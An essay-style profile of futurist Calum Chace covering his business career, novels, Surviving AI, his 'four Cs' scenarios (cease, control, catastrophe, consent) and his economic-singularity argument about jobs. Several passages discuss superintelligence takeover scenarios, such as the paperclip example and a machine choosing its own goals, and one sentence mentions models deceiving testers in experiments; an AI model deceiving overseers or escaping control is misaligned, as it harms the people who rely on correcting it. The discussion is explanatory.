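# Calum Chace: from business journalism and consulting to writing on AI

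## His career in journalism and business, and the move to AI

Calum Chace (born 1959) is a British writer and speaker on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2012 he has written novels and non-fiction about where the technology is heading, and in 2024 he co-founded Conscium, an AI safety company. Throughout his work, he argues that machines far cleverer than people could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He also argues that before such machines arrive, less capable ones may leave most people unable to earn a living.

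Chace turned to writing about AI in his early fifties, after about thirty years of reporting, selling, advising companies and running them. He had no technical degree and had not held a research post, whereas most of the better-known writers on the subject came from universities or laboratories. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, is a philosopher, Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, is a computer scientist, and Ray Kurzweil, whose work first got Chace interested in AI, is an inventor.

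Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or exceeds humans in every kind of thinking they can do. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the most capable human. The technological singularity is the point at which AI improves so far and so fast that the old rules no longer predict what follows. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point, such as the centre of a black hole, at which the usual equations stop giving sensible answers. *Calum Chace*, a profile on the Irish site of the speakers' agency London Speaker Bureau, explains his use of the word similarly. It places the technological singularity at the moment when machines reach and then pass the cognitive abilities of an adult human, which would make people the second smartest species on the planet. Chace calls the point at which machines do most paid work better and more cheaply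 than people the "economic singularity".

### Oxford, the BBC and business

Chace studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and graduated in 1981. Some biographies mention only philosophy, including *Calum Chace, MBA*, from the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Philosophy is also the subject he talks about, and he likes to say that he found out at Oxford that the science fiction of his boyhood was "philosophy in fancy dress". His biographies often repeat the line.

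He trained as a journalist at the BBC World Service and stayed about two years. By 1983 he was a sales and marketing manager, according to Champions Speakers' *Calum Chace*. His employer was the oil company BP, and according to Front Row Speakers' *Calum Chace*, he worked for it in both Britain and the United Arab Emirates. In 1990 he took a master's degree in business administration (MBA) at Cranfield, then moved into strategy consultancy. According to AI Speakers Agency's *Calum Chace*, he was a director of the consultancy AMR International for seven years before he joined KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and advisory firms.

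At KPMG, Chace was director of the media practice in the firm's strategic and commercial intelligence group, according to Speakers Associates' *Calum Chace*. Such work usually involves judging, for a client about to invest or buy, how a market will move and whether a company's plans for it are believable. It is probably the part of his business career closest to his later work, in which he told executives how a technology would change their markets and their need for staff.

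The agencies also mention the *Financial Times*. He wrote occasional articles for the paper, including "You win some, you lose some..." of 7 December 2004, but nothing suggests he was on its staff. His career after KPMG is less clear. Front Row Speakers says he returned to media and marketing and then became chief executive of a technology start-up. Speakers Associates says he was chief executive of several businesses, and Champions Speakers says he advised entrepreneurial companies as a consultant from 2005. These accounts could all be true, but nobody has published a list of the companies.

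Almost everything in this account comes from Chace himself or from agencies that earn money from his bookings, and the agencies plainly copy from him and from one another. Biographies from these sources are the basis for his Oxford degree, BBC training, BP job, MBA and years at AMR, and for his exact title and duties at KPMG. There is no particular reason to doubt these details, since the employers are large, the claims are modest and easy to check, and the agencies that give an order for his posts all give the same one. The biographies give fewer dates, and those for the later posts are mostly missing. Outside evidence exists for the *Financial Times* article, two books he co-wrote in 2000, and one company directorship in 2011.

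### Two guides to the internet

Both books were practical manuals, and neither was about AI. *The Internet Start-Up Bible* (Chace, Rowe and Read, 2000) explained how to start an online business and how to separate the hype about internet commerce from the reality. Random House published the 272-page paperback on 4 May 2000 and marketed it by asking readers whether they wanted to be dot-com millionaires.

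Read and her two co-authors open with the question "Hype or Revolution?" and then follow a company from the initial idea to the stock market. Readers first consider whether they are suited to starting a company, then learn how to evaluate an idea and write a business plan. The next chapters cover legal matters, research and funding, followed by marketing, design, technology, hiring and administration. Chapter 12, whose title ends in "Bingo!", covers flotation, the sale of shares to the public. The last chapter is called "You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet".

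The three had written the book for a boom, but it came out at the start of a crash. The Nasdaq, the American stock index most heavily weighted towards internet companies, had peaked on 10 March 2000, eight weeks before publication. Advice about customers and business plans is still useful in a slump, arguably more so. The flotation chapter must have aged fastest, because investors soon lost interest in young internet companies with no profits. Lifeboat Foundation calls the book a business bestseller but gives no sales figures.

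The second book, *The Internet Consumer Bible*, came out in December of the same year, when the Nasdaq had already fallen more than 40% from its peak. Read, Chace and Rowe wrote it for people who used the web and had no plans to make a fortune from it. They covered the basics (virus programs, firewalls, what makes a website good), then stages of life from birth to death, then shopping, leisure and personal organisation. Most chapters ended with a list of websites, each with a short description and a rating of one to five stars. The three also told readers which sites were a waste of time and what was still better done offline.

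By the end of 2000 Chace had twice told a lay audience how much to believe of the excitable talk about a new technology, as he would later do for AI. He had also backed the internet revolution just as the market turned against it. He was right in the long run, since online commerce did transform retailing and media, but a reader who had floated a company because of chapter 12 would have done badly that year. Everything he has since said about AI could likewise be right about the direction of change but wrong about the timing.

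### From Kurzweil to the first talks

Chace traces his interest in thinking machines to boyhood science fiction. In A-Speakers' *Interview with Calum Chace* (2017), he said that he had always expected humans to create an entity smarter than themselves, but not until centuries after his own death. He told Simon Cocking of the website Irish Tech News that his earlier estimate had been millennia.

In 1999 he read a book by Kurzweil, who argues that computing power grows exponentially and will bring machines of human ability within decades. Chace gives no title in either interview, but Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared that year. After reading the book, Chace thought a smarter entity might arrive in his own lifetime, sooner than he had expected, which made the consequences a practical question. He told A-Speakers he saw at once that they could be wonderful or grim, and that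 people had better work out how to get the wonderful version.

Chace told Cocking that Kurzweil seemed "almost wilfully to ignore" the downsides. That is a little hard on Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on the promise and peril of new technologies. Chace adopted Kurzweil's timetable but added his own worry about the downsides.

He did not act on any of this for more than a decade. The year after reading Kurzweil, he was publishing guides to the web, and he stayed in business for another twelve years. When Cocking asked whether his present work was a logical progression from his past, Chace said nothing in his career had been "logical or even deliberate", though in hindsight he traces a path from science fiction to Kurzweil to his new vocation. He had enjoyed business, did not wish he had switched sooner, and thought his timing for writing and speaking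 about AI was about right.

Chace's last business post before he turned to AI is the one with a public record. The British company register, in Companies House's *Weeding Technologies Limited*, lists him as a director from 23 March to 24 November 2011. The company sells Foamstream, a herbicide-free treatment for weeds and moss that went on the market in 2011, according to the trade profile in Landscape & Amenity's *Weeding Technologies*. AI Speakers Agency says that Chace became the company's chief executive in 2009. The register does not show whether this is right, because it covers directors and a chief executive need not be one. But its earliest appointments, those of Chace and one other man, date from 23 March 2011, and British law requires a company to have a director from the start, so if he was running the business in 2009, it had not yet taken its present legal form.

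He left that board in late November 2011, which fits the year every biography gives for his change of career, 2012. The Lifeboat Foundation says he "retired" in 2012 to focus on writing but continued to serve as chairman and coach to growing companies. It also lists him as the founder of 3Cs Limited. His early books on AI carry the imprint Three Cs, so he seems to have published them himself.

Chace's first book on AI was a thriller, *Pandora's Brain*, about the arrival of the first superintelligence. While working on the idea, he began giving talks, at first to people who already shared his interest. He attributes the wider demand to what he calls the "three wise men" moment of 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates all said publicly that superintelligence was probably coming and would be either the best or the worst thing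 ever to happen to humanity. Journalists began paying attention, newspapers filled with pictures of the Terminator, and people from many backgrounds asked Chace to explain what was real and what was hype. He wrote his two non-fiction books, *Surviving AI* and *The Economic Singularity*, in response.

This recollection, from 2017, simplifies events. Gates made his best-known remark in January 2015, and the three men did not all say the same thing; the best-or-worst formula is more typical of Hawking than of Gates. But the main point holds up well enough. Public concern about superintelligence did jump in those months, and Chace was well placed to respond to it because he had already written a novel on the subject and had some talks ready. *Surviving AI* came out in July 2015.

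### The keynote career

Speaking then became a career of its own. The agencies mostly sell the same four talks, which Champions Speakers describes. "Surviving AI" covers what AI is, whether people can build it at human level, and whether a superintelligence would like us. "The Philosophy of AI" covers consciousness, whether a machine could be a moral agent, and the hypothesis that our world is a computer simulation. "The Economic Singularity – a Jobless Future" covers exponential growth and the "Luddite fallacy", economists' name for the belief that machines cause lasting unemployment. It ends with advice on how to be happy without a job and a call to arms. The fourth talk combines the economic singularity with the technological one. London Speaker Bureau's *Calum Chace*, on the agency's main site, also lists more ordinary corporate subjects, such as digital transformation and the metaverse.

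Testimonials published by Speakers Associates suggest that Calum Chace speaks to mixed audiences. Several are from banks and accountants (Barclays, the private bank Hoare, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, PwC). Others are from the Royal College of Defence Studies, a leaders' conference in Kuwait, a London sixth form, a Rotary club and a branch of the University of the Third Age in Marbella. The comments are all warm, but they were chosen to sell bookings and show only that organisers enjoyed the talks. Their wording is not always reliable either. Chace's own website quotes Procter & Gamble's praise for a 2021 talk on why "digital" matters, while London Speaker Bureau prints a shorter, smoother version in which the company invited him to talk about digital transformation.

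Chace told A-Speakers that his thirty years in business ground him in realism as a speaker. In the same answer he said that few people were prepared to follow the argument about technological unemployment (lasting loss of work caused by machines) to where it "inevitably leads", and that he was trying to recruit more. There is some tension between these claims, because a business career gives a speaker credibility with executives and may well help him see how a firm would decide to replace staff, but it is not much evidence about whether most human work will disappear. He found executives more receptive than politicians, saying in 2017 that senior business people were catching up fast while politicians outside the United States were mostly "asleep at the wheel".

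The number of talks he has given is uncertain. London Speaker Bureau says over 120 in 18 countries on five continents "in the last four years", but doesn't date the claim. Oration Speakers' *Calum Chace* gives the same 120 talks and 18 countries as totals for his whole career. AI Speakers Agency says "over 18" countries. His own website lists 18 countries and five continents but no number of talks. Most likely somebody counted once, some years ago, and the agencies have repeated the figure ever since. If so, he has probably given well over 120 by now, since he was averaging about thirty a year when the count was made. The figure of 18 countries is believable, because the places named beside the testimonials on the Speakers Associates page, which range from Central Europe to New Delhi and Maryland, already cover 14, though on only three continents.

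Rankings of futurists are the other measure of his standing, but they are weaker evidence than their titles suggest. In 2019 the technology site ReadWrite published a list of 50 futurists to book for a conference. Brian Solis (2019), an analyst on the list, quotes the introduction by its compiler, Brett Anderson, who says he chose people who keep an eye on technology, stay ahead of trends and are in high demand at events. The list is therefore a guide to the speaking market, and its criteria don't include whether anyone's forecasts came true.

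The website Global Gurus uses a scoring system for its yearly top 30. Grill (2026), a speaker whom the site ranked 19th, gives the weights in *Global AI Keynote Speaker Andrew Grill Named Global Guru Top 30 Futurist*. Public opinion and originality of ideas count for 30% each, impact and practicality together for 20%, and presentation style, publications and the "guru factor" together for the last 20%, with no weight given to accuracy.

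Chace came sixth in Global Gurus' *World's Top 30 Futurist Professionals for 2025*, two places above Kurzweil, the man who had set him thinking. In the 2026 list he was 26th, one place below Kurzweil. His entry doesn't explain the fall, since its text comes from his own website and is the same in both years. Kurzweil's 2026 entry still lists a book as due out in June 2024. Global Gurus says its revenue comes from advertisers, not from the gurus, so there is no reason to think that anyone pays for a place. Chace's twenty-place drop looks more like a swing in votes than a reassessment of his ideas.

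The agencies also say that 360Thinker listed Chace among its top 25 thought leaders on AI and its top 10 on autonomous vehicles, although none of his books is about cars. Champions Speakers dates both listings to 2022.

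## Superintelligence in his novels and in Surviving AI

Chace's standing as a futurist comes mainly from his books about AI. His novel *Pandora's Brain* follows Matt, a shy student who discovers that his father, who recently died, had been involved in research that could produce the first conscious machine. A Russian billionaire leads one group that wants to build it, the US military backs another, and kidnappers seize Matt during the struggle. After a rescue at sea and several murders, Matt has learned that such a machine could make people immortal or wipe them out instantly. A decision at the UN General Assembly forces him to make his own decision.

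By the start of Chace's sequel, *Pandora's Oracle*, Matt is an uploaded mind running on a supercomputer. A group inside the US intelligence services captured and froze him before he could achieve much. A couple of years later, the group needs his help against a threat to all humanity. He agrees to help but has plans of his own.

Uploading lets Chace avoid a difficulty he described in a 2015 Five Books interview with Roell, *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*. He said he would love to write about a superintelligent creature but isn't superintelligent himself: "Could an ant write a book about the inner life of a human?" Matt, a student who is turning into a superintelligence, still has human memories and attachments, so readers can guess at what he wants. His captors need him but can't be sure what he will do once they let him run. Chace's non-fiction deals with the same problem without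 a human character. The problem is milder in the novels because Matt starts out with human values, which a machine built from scratch might lack.

Sources differ on when *Pandora's Brain* was published. Goodreads says it was first published on 4 February 2014, and is the only source for that exact day, while Apple's bookshop gives 14 March 2015 for the ebook. Chace himself gives 2014 in *Free review copies of Pandora’s Oracle*, but he was promoting the novel in late March 2015, when the podcaster Nikola Danaylov published an interview with him (Danaylov, 2015, *Calum Chace on Pandora’s Brain*). Most likely a first version appeared in 2014 and the main release followed in March 2015.

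The book trade's record dates *Surviving AI* (Chace, 2015) to 29 July 2015. Some biographies give September, probably because of the launch event, which was at Google's London Campus on 15 September, according to Chace's *Eight big (AI) announcements in 2015*. The ebook and audiobook reached a third edition in 2020. Chace drafted his second novel in 2015, disliked the result and decided that he was probably not a novelist. Years later, a writing coach guided him through a complete line-by-line rewrite, and the novel, *Pandora's Oracle* (Chace, 2021), came out on 21 February 2021.

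### The argument, step by step

*Surviving AI* is a short guide for newcomers. Its four parts cover the narrow AI of the day, AGI, superintelligence and "friendly AI", meaning AI whose designers have made sure it is safe for people. Danaylov (2016), in *Calum Chace on Surviving AI*, calls the book a companion to the first novel. Several Goodreads readers wanted more technical depth, which is fair, but the argument is easy to follow. Most of it also appears in the interview with Roell.

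Chace begins with computing power. By the usual version of Moore's law, the amount that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months, and he thinks people have no intuitive grasp of what such doubling does. Thirty one-metre strides take a walker 30 metres. If each stride after the first is instead twice as long as the one before, Chace says, the 29th reaches the Moon and the 30th brings the walker home. He is right. The total after *n* strides is 2ⁿ − 1 metres, so after 28 strides the walker has covered about 268,000 km and is some 116,000 km short of the Moon. The 29th stride is another 268,000 km long and goes well past it. The 30th is 537,000 km long, and if the walker turns round to take it, it ends one metre behind the starting point.

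The sum shows how fast doubling adds up if it continues. It doesn't show that computing power will double 30 more times, which would take 45 years at 18 months per doubling, or that a billion times more computing power makes a machine a billion times cleverer, or even twice as clever. The walker also knows how far away the Moon is, whereas nobody knows how much computation AGI needs. Chace gives another version in *The Four Cs*, an article he wrote after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. A referee puts one drop of water in a sealed football stadium, then two drops a minute later, then four. The stadium is full after 49 minutes, but after 45 it is only 7% full. This better illustrates how little warning people might get, but it also relies on a known quantity, the size of the stadium.

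Part of Chace's case that AGI is possible is that brains are made of matter and produce minds, so engineers should in principle be able to build something that does the same. According to sive.rs' reading notes on *Surviving AI*, he thinks someone can build an AGI, "probably, as long as we don't go extinct first". One route is to slice a brain very thinly, map its 85 billion neurons and reconstruct them in a computer. Chace told Roell that this was harder than people once thought, because each neuron is more like a small computer than a single switch. He quoted an estimate that a brain performs 10²¹ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, which left it 15 doublings short, or about 22 years at the pace of Moore's law. But Chace expected AGI in four to eight decades, so he must have allowed a lot of time for things other than faster chips.

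An AGI could design a better version of itself, which could then design a better one again. In *Surviving AI*, Chace sees "no compelling reason" why this should stop at ten, a hundred or a million times human intelligence. He adds that signals travel at about 100 metres a second in the brain and 200 million metres a second in a computer, so a brain copied onto a computer might run two million times faster. But this compares only signal speeds, and a computer with too few processors can still take a long time to do the brain's calculations.

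Such a machine could do harm without hating anyone. Chace borrows his main example from Bostrom, who calls it a cartoon. The owner of a paperclip company builds the first AGI and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AGI works out that people are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, and after using up the people it starts on the planets. A kinder goal might be no safer. Chace told Roell that a machine instructed to "make all humans happy" might obey by putting everyone in little coffins, feeding them through a drip and stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains for ever. He doubts that anybody can write down a goal that would always be good for us, since people disagree about what wellbeing is and contradict themselves about their own.

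He concludes from this that the result will probably be very good or very bad, and that people have to solve the safety problem before the first AGI arrives. In 2015 he was "reasonably hopeful" because he thought there was plenty of time.

### What he took from Kurzweil and Bostrom

The first half of this argument, including the exponential curve, comes largely from Kurzweil, and the second half largely from Bostrom. Chace defends Kurzweil against people who call him a snake-oil salesman and admires how thoroughly he answers objections. But he told Roell that Kurzweil was too optimistic about the date and the consequences, and "always seems to be devoid of doubt". Kurzweil expected AGI in 2029 and uploading by 2045.

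Bostrom contributed the idea that Kurzweil is only half right, because the same technology could also be terrible. Chace credits *Superintelligence* (2014) with making the subject respectable enough for Hawking, Musk and Gates to speak about it, but he disagrees with Bostrom about whether a machine would keep its goals. Bostrom argues that a capable machine would normally protect its final goal, since a machine built to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it dropped that goal. Chace thinks a superintelligence might look at the goals we gave it, decide it knew better and choose others. The disagreement matters a lot for safety work because it affects whether getting the first goal right could solve the problem permanently.

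### Two weak steps

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that runaway self-improvement depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so steady progress takes more and more effort, and huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in what computers can do. A machine that redesigned itself would run into both problems.

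Chace's usual reply on exponential growth is Kurzweil's argument that integrated circuits are the fifth technology in a trend that goes back to vacuum tubes and earlier, and that another, perhaps optical or quantum computing, will take over when they reach their limits. This answers people who think that chips will stop improving, but not Thorstad, who is asking what the extra computing power would achieve. Chace also has a more modest reply, and I think it is the better one to judge him by.

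Chace told Roell that nobody knows how long the exponential growth will last, but that AGI's impact would be so massive that people have to take the possibility seriously. That is enough to justify safety research, but not to predict when AGI might arrive.

Events since then have supported Chace's view that more computing power would produce much more capable machines. It is less settled whether those machines can take over their own improvement. 80,000 Hours' 2026 review of the evidence, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, has a section headed "AI starts to build itself… maybe". The computer scientist Cal Newport is more dismissive, and says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence. Even if he is right about those two companies, Chace's 2015 forecast could still prove correct,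 since it allowed until 2095 for superintelligence to arrive.

Chace's claim that middling outcomes are unlikely is shakier. He compared the future to a "strange attractor" in chaos theory, which is a set of states that a chaotic system stays close to without repeating itself. Nothing in the mathematics makes the extremes more likely than the middle. Elsewhere in the same interview, he makes a better argument that a superintelligence's power would make both extremes more likely. People can live only in a narrow range of conditions, and a superintelligence could change the air or use up materials that we need. If it were on our side, it could use the same power to end poverty and ageing.

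This works best if a single machine ends up in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, treats an AI takeover as one challenge among many, including a takeover by whoever controls the superintelligence, new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Humanity could handle some of these well and others badly, and end up somewhere in between. Chace's podcast co-host David Wood warns of one such outcome in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a 2025 post on his blog dw2, in which AI produces more than enough for everyone while a small number of people control the systems.

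Chace had described something similar himself, telling Roell that a minority who owned all the AIs might use them to enhance their own minds and bodies until they were practically a different species. He placed this in the economic singularity, before superintelligence, so he could reply that the owners would lose control once the machines became clever enough. Perhaps they would, but if the owners kept control, most people could spend a very long time neither extinct nor in paradise.

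### From 2095 to 2030

Four to eight decades from 2015 is between 2055 and 2095. This estimate was more cautious than the blurb for his novel *Pandora's Brain*, which said that around half of AI researchers expected a conscious machine of at least human level by 2050.

Ten years later, in the Forbes article *The Road to Superintelligence* (13 November 2025), Chace wrote that most people in AI expected superintelligence within years or decades. He gave 2030 as one common estimate but didn't adopt it as his own. He used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that can do any cognitive task an adult human can, which he had called AGI in 2015, and suggested retiring "AGI" because it had acquired too many definitions. Both forecasts therefore concern the same event. The 2030 estimate is 25 years before the earliest date he gave in 2015, and one year after Kurzweil's 2029, which he had thought too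 optimistic.

Most of the article lists 21 things that people have and, in his view, machines lack. They range from consciousness and volition to causal discovery, a feel for how liquids and squishy objects behave, and the ability to handle office politics. When machines have them all, he says, superintelligence will have arrived or very nearly. But a machine might outperform people without some of them, so the list can't show how close superintelligence is. Chace himself notes that experts disagree about whether consciousness is necessary. In 2015 he had passed on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that computers would have common sense within ten years, but in November 2025 he still listed it among the things machines lacked.

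Parts of the list aged quickly. Chace wrote that AIs seldom discover useful, transferable novelty and struggle to propose new abstractions. 80,000 Hours lists a breakthrough in mathematics by OpenAI among its evidence for 2026. A breakthrough like this doesn't have to open a new field, but it is hard to make without useful novelty. Chace also called machines "brittle in deception" and expected them to improve, though models had already deceived their testers in experiments. But 80,000 Hours also found that AI still struggled to run a business, which fits what Chace wrote about long plans and messy social situations.

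Expert opinion has moved in the same direction as his dates. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026, after a period of scepticism in 2025. If they are right, most of the "quite a lot of time" that made Chace hopeful in 2015 has gone.

### Can anyone stop it?

In March 2015 Chace told Danaylov that AI "can't be stopped", so people had to try to influence it for the best. He was less absolute by that summer. In *Surviving AI* he argues that a ban on AI research would fail, but he also suggests waiting for a "Sputnik moment", a clear sign that AGI is close. If safety work was lagging at that point, he writes, "we could impose the ban on further AI research". His only explanation for why a ban would work then but not now is the hope that researchers could by then identify the particular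 work that had to stop.

Chace returned to the question with a fuller scheme of four scenarios in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month moratorium. In "Cease", the whole world stops developing advanced AI. In "Control", people find a way to constrain machines much cleverer than themselves. In "Catastrophe", a superintelligence fears, dislikes or ignores us and changes something we can't live without. In "Consent", the superintelligence decides that we are harmless and of some value, and perhaps helps us.

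The scheme improves on "best or worst" because it separates what people might do from what a machine might decide. Chace thinks both human options, a moratorium and control, are implausible. The West and China might manage a moratorium for a while, but as computing gets cheaper, rogue states, criminal organisations and errant billionaires will be able to build advanced AI too. Chace doesn't mention that, by the same reasoning, a pause is easiest to enforce early, while the necessary computers are still expensive and few companies own them. He argues against control by asking how an ant could control a human. But ants didn't design humans, and the designers of an AI at least get to choose its first goals.

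Chace soon softened his position slightly. In June 2023, *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence* (Chace and Wood, 2023) discussed why "Cease" looked more credible than it had a few years before, and whether it might become a "Plan B". It cited dictators who had turned away from very risky weapons, and the difficulties facing a "Turing Police" that would watch for dangerous AI projects. It also noted that ceasing and controlling share a problem, since either would have to last for ever.

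Support for slowing down has grown since then. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the world may at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement". A slower pace would allow more time for the safety work Chace has been asking for since 2015, though neither the call nor OpenAI's statement amounts to the permanent, universal halt he considers impossible.

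Chace himself hopes for consent. The follow-up episode, *Catastrophe and consent*, discusses a reason to think consent is the most likely outcome, and the possibility that an AGI would find human culture shallow and uninspiring. Wood and Chace still wanted people to keep working on control as a moonshot. In the best future, according to Chace, people would upload their minds and merge with the superintelligence. They would no longer be human, he says, but would live as long as they wanted, which "doesn't sound too bad to me".

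## The economic singularity: his argument about jobs

Chace expects paid work to run out for most people well before anyone can upload a mind. Chace (2025) defined the economic singularity in Forbes as the point at which "the vast majority of humans" have no jobs left. Ten years earlier, he had made a milder claim to Roell, that "many or perhaps most of us" might no longer be able to work. He calls this a singularity because he finds it hard to see how an economy would operate after that point.

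### Who coined the term

Chace says he coined the term "economic singularity", and the dates mostly support him for the meaning he gives it. He used it on 3 September 2015 in *Two Singularities*, an article for Danaylov's website. In the same month the economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, issued a working paper called *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Probably neither man took the phrase from the other, and someone else may well have combined two such ordinary words earlier. A 2024 post on Wood's blog, *disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance*, credits Chace with the term, but Wood co-hosts a podcast with him and so is not an independent source.

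Nordhaus instead used the term for the point at which computing and AI cross a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he ran six tests and concluded that such an acceleration was unlikely before 2100. For example, productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was slowing down.

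Rapid growth and mass job losses could each happen without the other, so Nordhaus could be right about growth and Chace right about work. One of the six tests, capital's share of income, applies to both arguments. Nordhaus expected this share, which goes to owners rather than workers, to approach 100% near a singularity. It would also approach 100% if machines did nearly all the work, because nearly all the income would go to their owners.

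### From muscle to mind

Chace first set out the case at length in *The Economic Singularity: Artificial Intelligence and the Death of Capitalism* (2016). Later editions have a more optimistic subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism*, a play on the left-wing slogan "fully automated luxury communism".

He summarised the argument in a 2016 article with the same title as the book. He begins by conceding that economists are right that automation has not caused lasting unemployment so far, because it makes production cheaper, which creates wealth, then demand, then new jobs. In the Forbes article he allows one exception, the horse. About 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915, and the country has about two million today. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, which was all that horses had to offer, while people moved to work that used their minds.

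Chace argues that AI replaces thinking. He wrote that by 2016 machines could classify faces better than people and were catching up in speech and language. Most workers in rich countries have service jobs that rely on these abilities. Once machines have them too, he can't see what work people would move to next.

Economists suggested that people would keep work requiring creativity and empathy, and expected people and machines to work in pairs. Chace replied that few people are exceptionally creative at work. He also argued that creativity only means combining ideas in a new way, which machines can do. His example was the DeepMind system that taught itself to play Atari games and found a new way to win at Pong. (The system's famous trick, tunnelling through a wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, was in Breakout.) He accepted that machines have no empathy but thought they could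 fake it very well, and pointed to patients' fondness for Paro, a robotic baby seal.

Economists also expect new kinds of job that nobody can yet imagine. Chace replied that, according to American labour statistics, 80% of today's job categories existed in 1900 and 90% of people work in jobs that did. These figures depend heavily on how broad a category is, since a web designer may count as a new occupation or just as a designer. They also count against his argument, because if nearly everyone still works in a kind of job that existed in 1900, then the old occupations took in the millions who left the farms, and the economy needed few new ones.

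His better reply is that the new jobs need not go to people. A machine that could do the old work could probably learn the new work too, and sooner than a redundant accountant could retrain. This made him more radical than the writers he recommended to Roell. By his account, the software entrepreneur Martin Ford thought that most people would go on working, though many would need a top-up to their income. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT thought that full employment could survive if society handled the transition well.

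The economist Robin Hanson, whom Chace's book mentions 15 times, reviewed it in *on economic singularity*. He complained that Chace's main evidence for thinking "this time is different" was a series of impressive recent demonstrations, and that people had given the same reason in every earlier automation boom. The criticism was fair when the book was written in 2016 but is weaker now that machines do much more of the thinking Chace had in mind. Even so, people still can't tell from what machines can do how many people will have jobs.

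*Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018) combines this argument with the one in *Surviving AI*. Chace attributes both singularities to the same exponential improvement in machines, and he expects the economic one first because a machine can take over paid work without matching people at everything. In 2015 he expected the economic singularity by about 2045 and AGI between 2055 and 2095. In *Forbes* he called 2040 "a very reasonable possibility" for the economic singularity and expected a gap of only a few years between the two. That would put superintelligence in the 2040s, leaving people very little time to enjoy or repair an economy without jobs before it arrived.

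### Work at £5 a day

Mainstream economists have a stronger objection than the one about new jobs. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing up work even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still earns more by leaving the typing to him and spending the time on legal work. Similarly, even if machines outdid people at every task, their owners would have a limited number of them and would use them where they earned most. People could do the rest. Chace's point that machines could do the new jobs too doesn't answer this objection, because the principle applies even if they can.

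But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a decent wage. Suppose a machine does a day's human work for £5. Employers have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, so competition pushes the pay towards £5. People may still find work but be unable to live on what it pays. Something like this happened to horses. After 1915 there were still loads for them to pull, but fewer and fewer of those loads earned enough to cover their feed.

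How far pay would fall depends on how scarce the machines are. If the machine in the example could earn £500 a day designing drugs, its owner would not hire it out for £5 to do filing, and the person who did the filing could ask for more. Chace expects machines to keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, which would remove this protection. But £5 might buy a lot in an economy of very cheap goods. So the objection is stronger against his 2025 definition, in which most people have no jobs at all, than against the milder claim that many could not earn a living.

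### 14% or 47%

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation over the next two decades. Later estimates were much lower. Frey mentions one of 9% from researchers in Mannheim and one of 14% from the OECD in *Automation and the future of work*.

The OECD's figure, published in March 2018, covers 32 countries and about 66 million jobs, and "high risk" means a probability of automation of more than 70%. A further 32% of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%, and The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* gave a total of 210 million jobs for the two groups. In the United States, the high-risk share was about 10%.

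Most of the difference comes from the unit of analysis. Frey and Osborne gave everyone with the same job title the same risk. According to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), the OECD's researchers used the Survey of Adult Skills to see what individual workers did on the job. One carpenter may repeat the same cuts in a factory while another works alone in old houses and negotiates with the owners, and the second is harder to replace.

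The BBC asked Chace for comment, and its report is available from RNZ as *AI poses less risk to jobs than feared* (2018). He said such studies ignore how fast AI is improving, and that it is "a foolish person who declares today the limitations" of future machines. He thought it "at least a serious possibility" that many or most people would be unemployable within 30 years.

Chace was right about the method. The OECD treated creativity and complex reasoning as protection against automation, found no measurable sign that AI was affecting highly educated workers, and saw the most risk for cleaners, farm labourers and people who prepare food. Language models have since reversed much of this. The OECD's warning that entry-level jobs were more at risk than those needing experience has held up better. But faster progress in AI would raise only the number of jobs that machines could do, and neither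 study estimated how many people would end up out of work.

### Income without jobs

Chace doesn't think a world without jobs would be bad. He thinks people could spend their time learning, playing, travelling and working on their own projects. In 2015 he listed meaning among the "massive problems" of such a world, but by 2025 he considered the worry mistaken. In Forbes he cites a Gallup survey of 128,000 people in which only 20% felt engaged at work, and names three groups who live happily without jobs: aristocrats, comfortably-off pensioners and children. All three have their living costs covered without a job, which tends to support his view that the hard problem is income.

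Many people propose universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to every citizen, whether or not they work. Chace agrees with its main idea, that an economy without jobs must redistribute a great deal of money. But he objects to "universal" because a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a young person starting out, and to "basic" because a basic payment would be too stingy for an economy in which machines produce enormous wealth. A state could easily meet the first objection by paying extra benefits on top of a UBI. The second is about the size of the payment, and raises the question of who would fund it.

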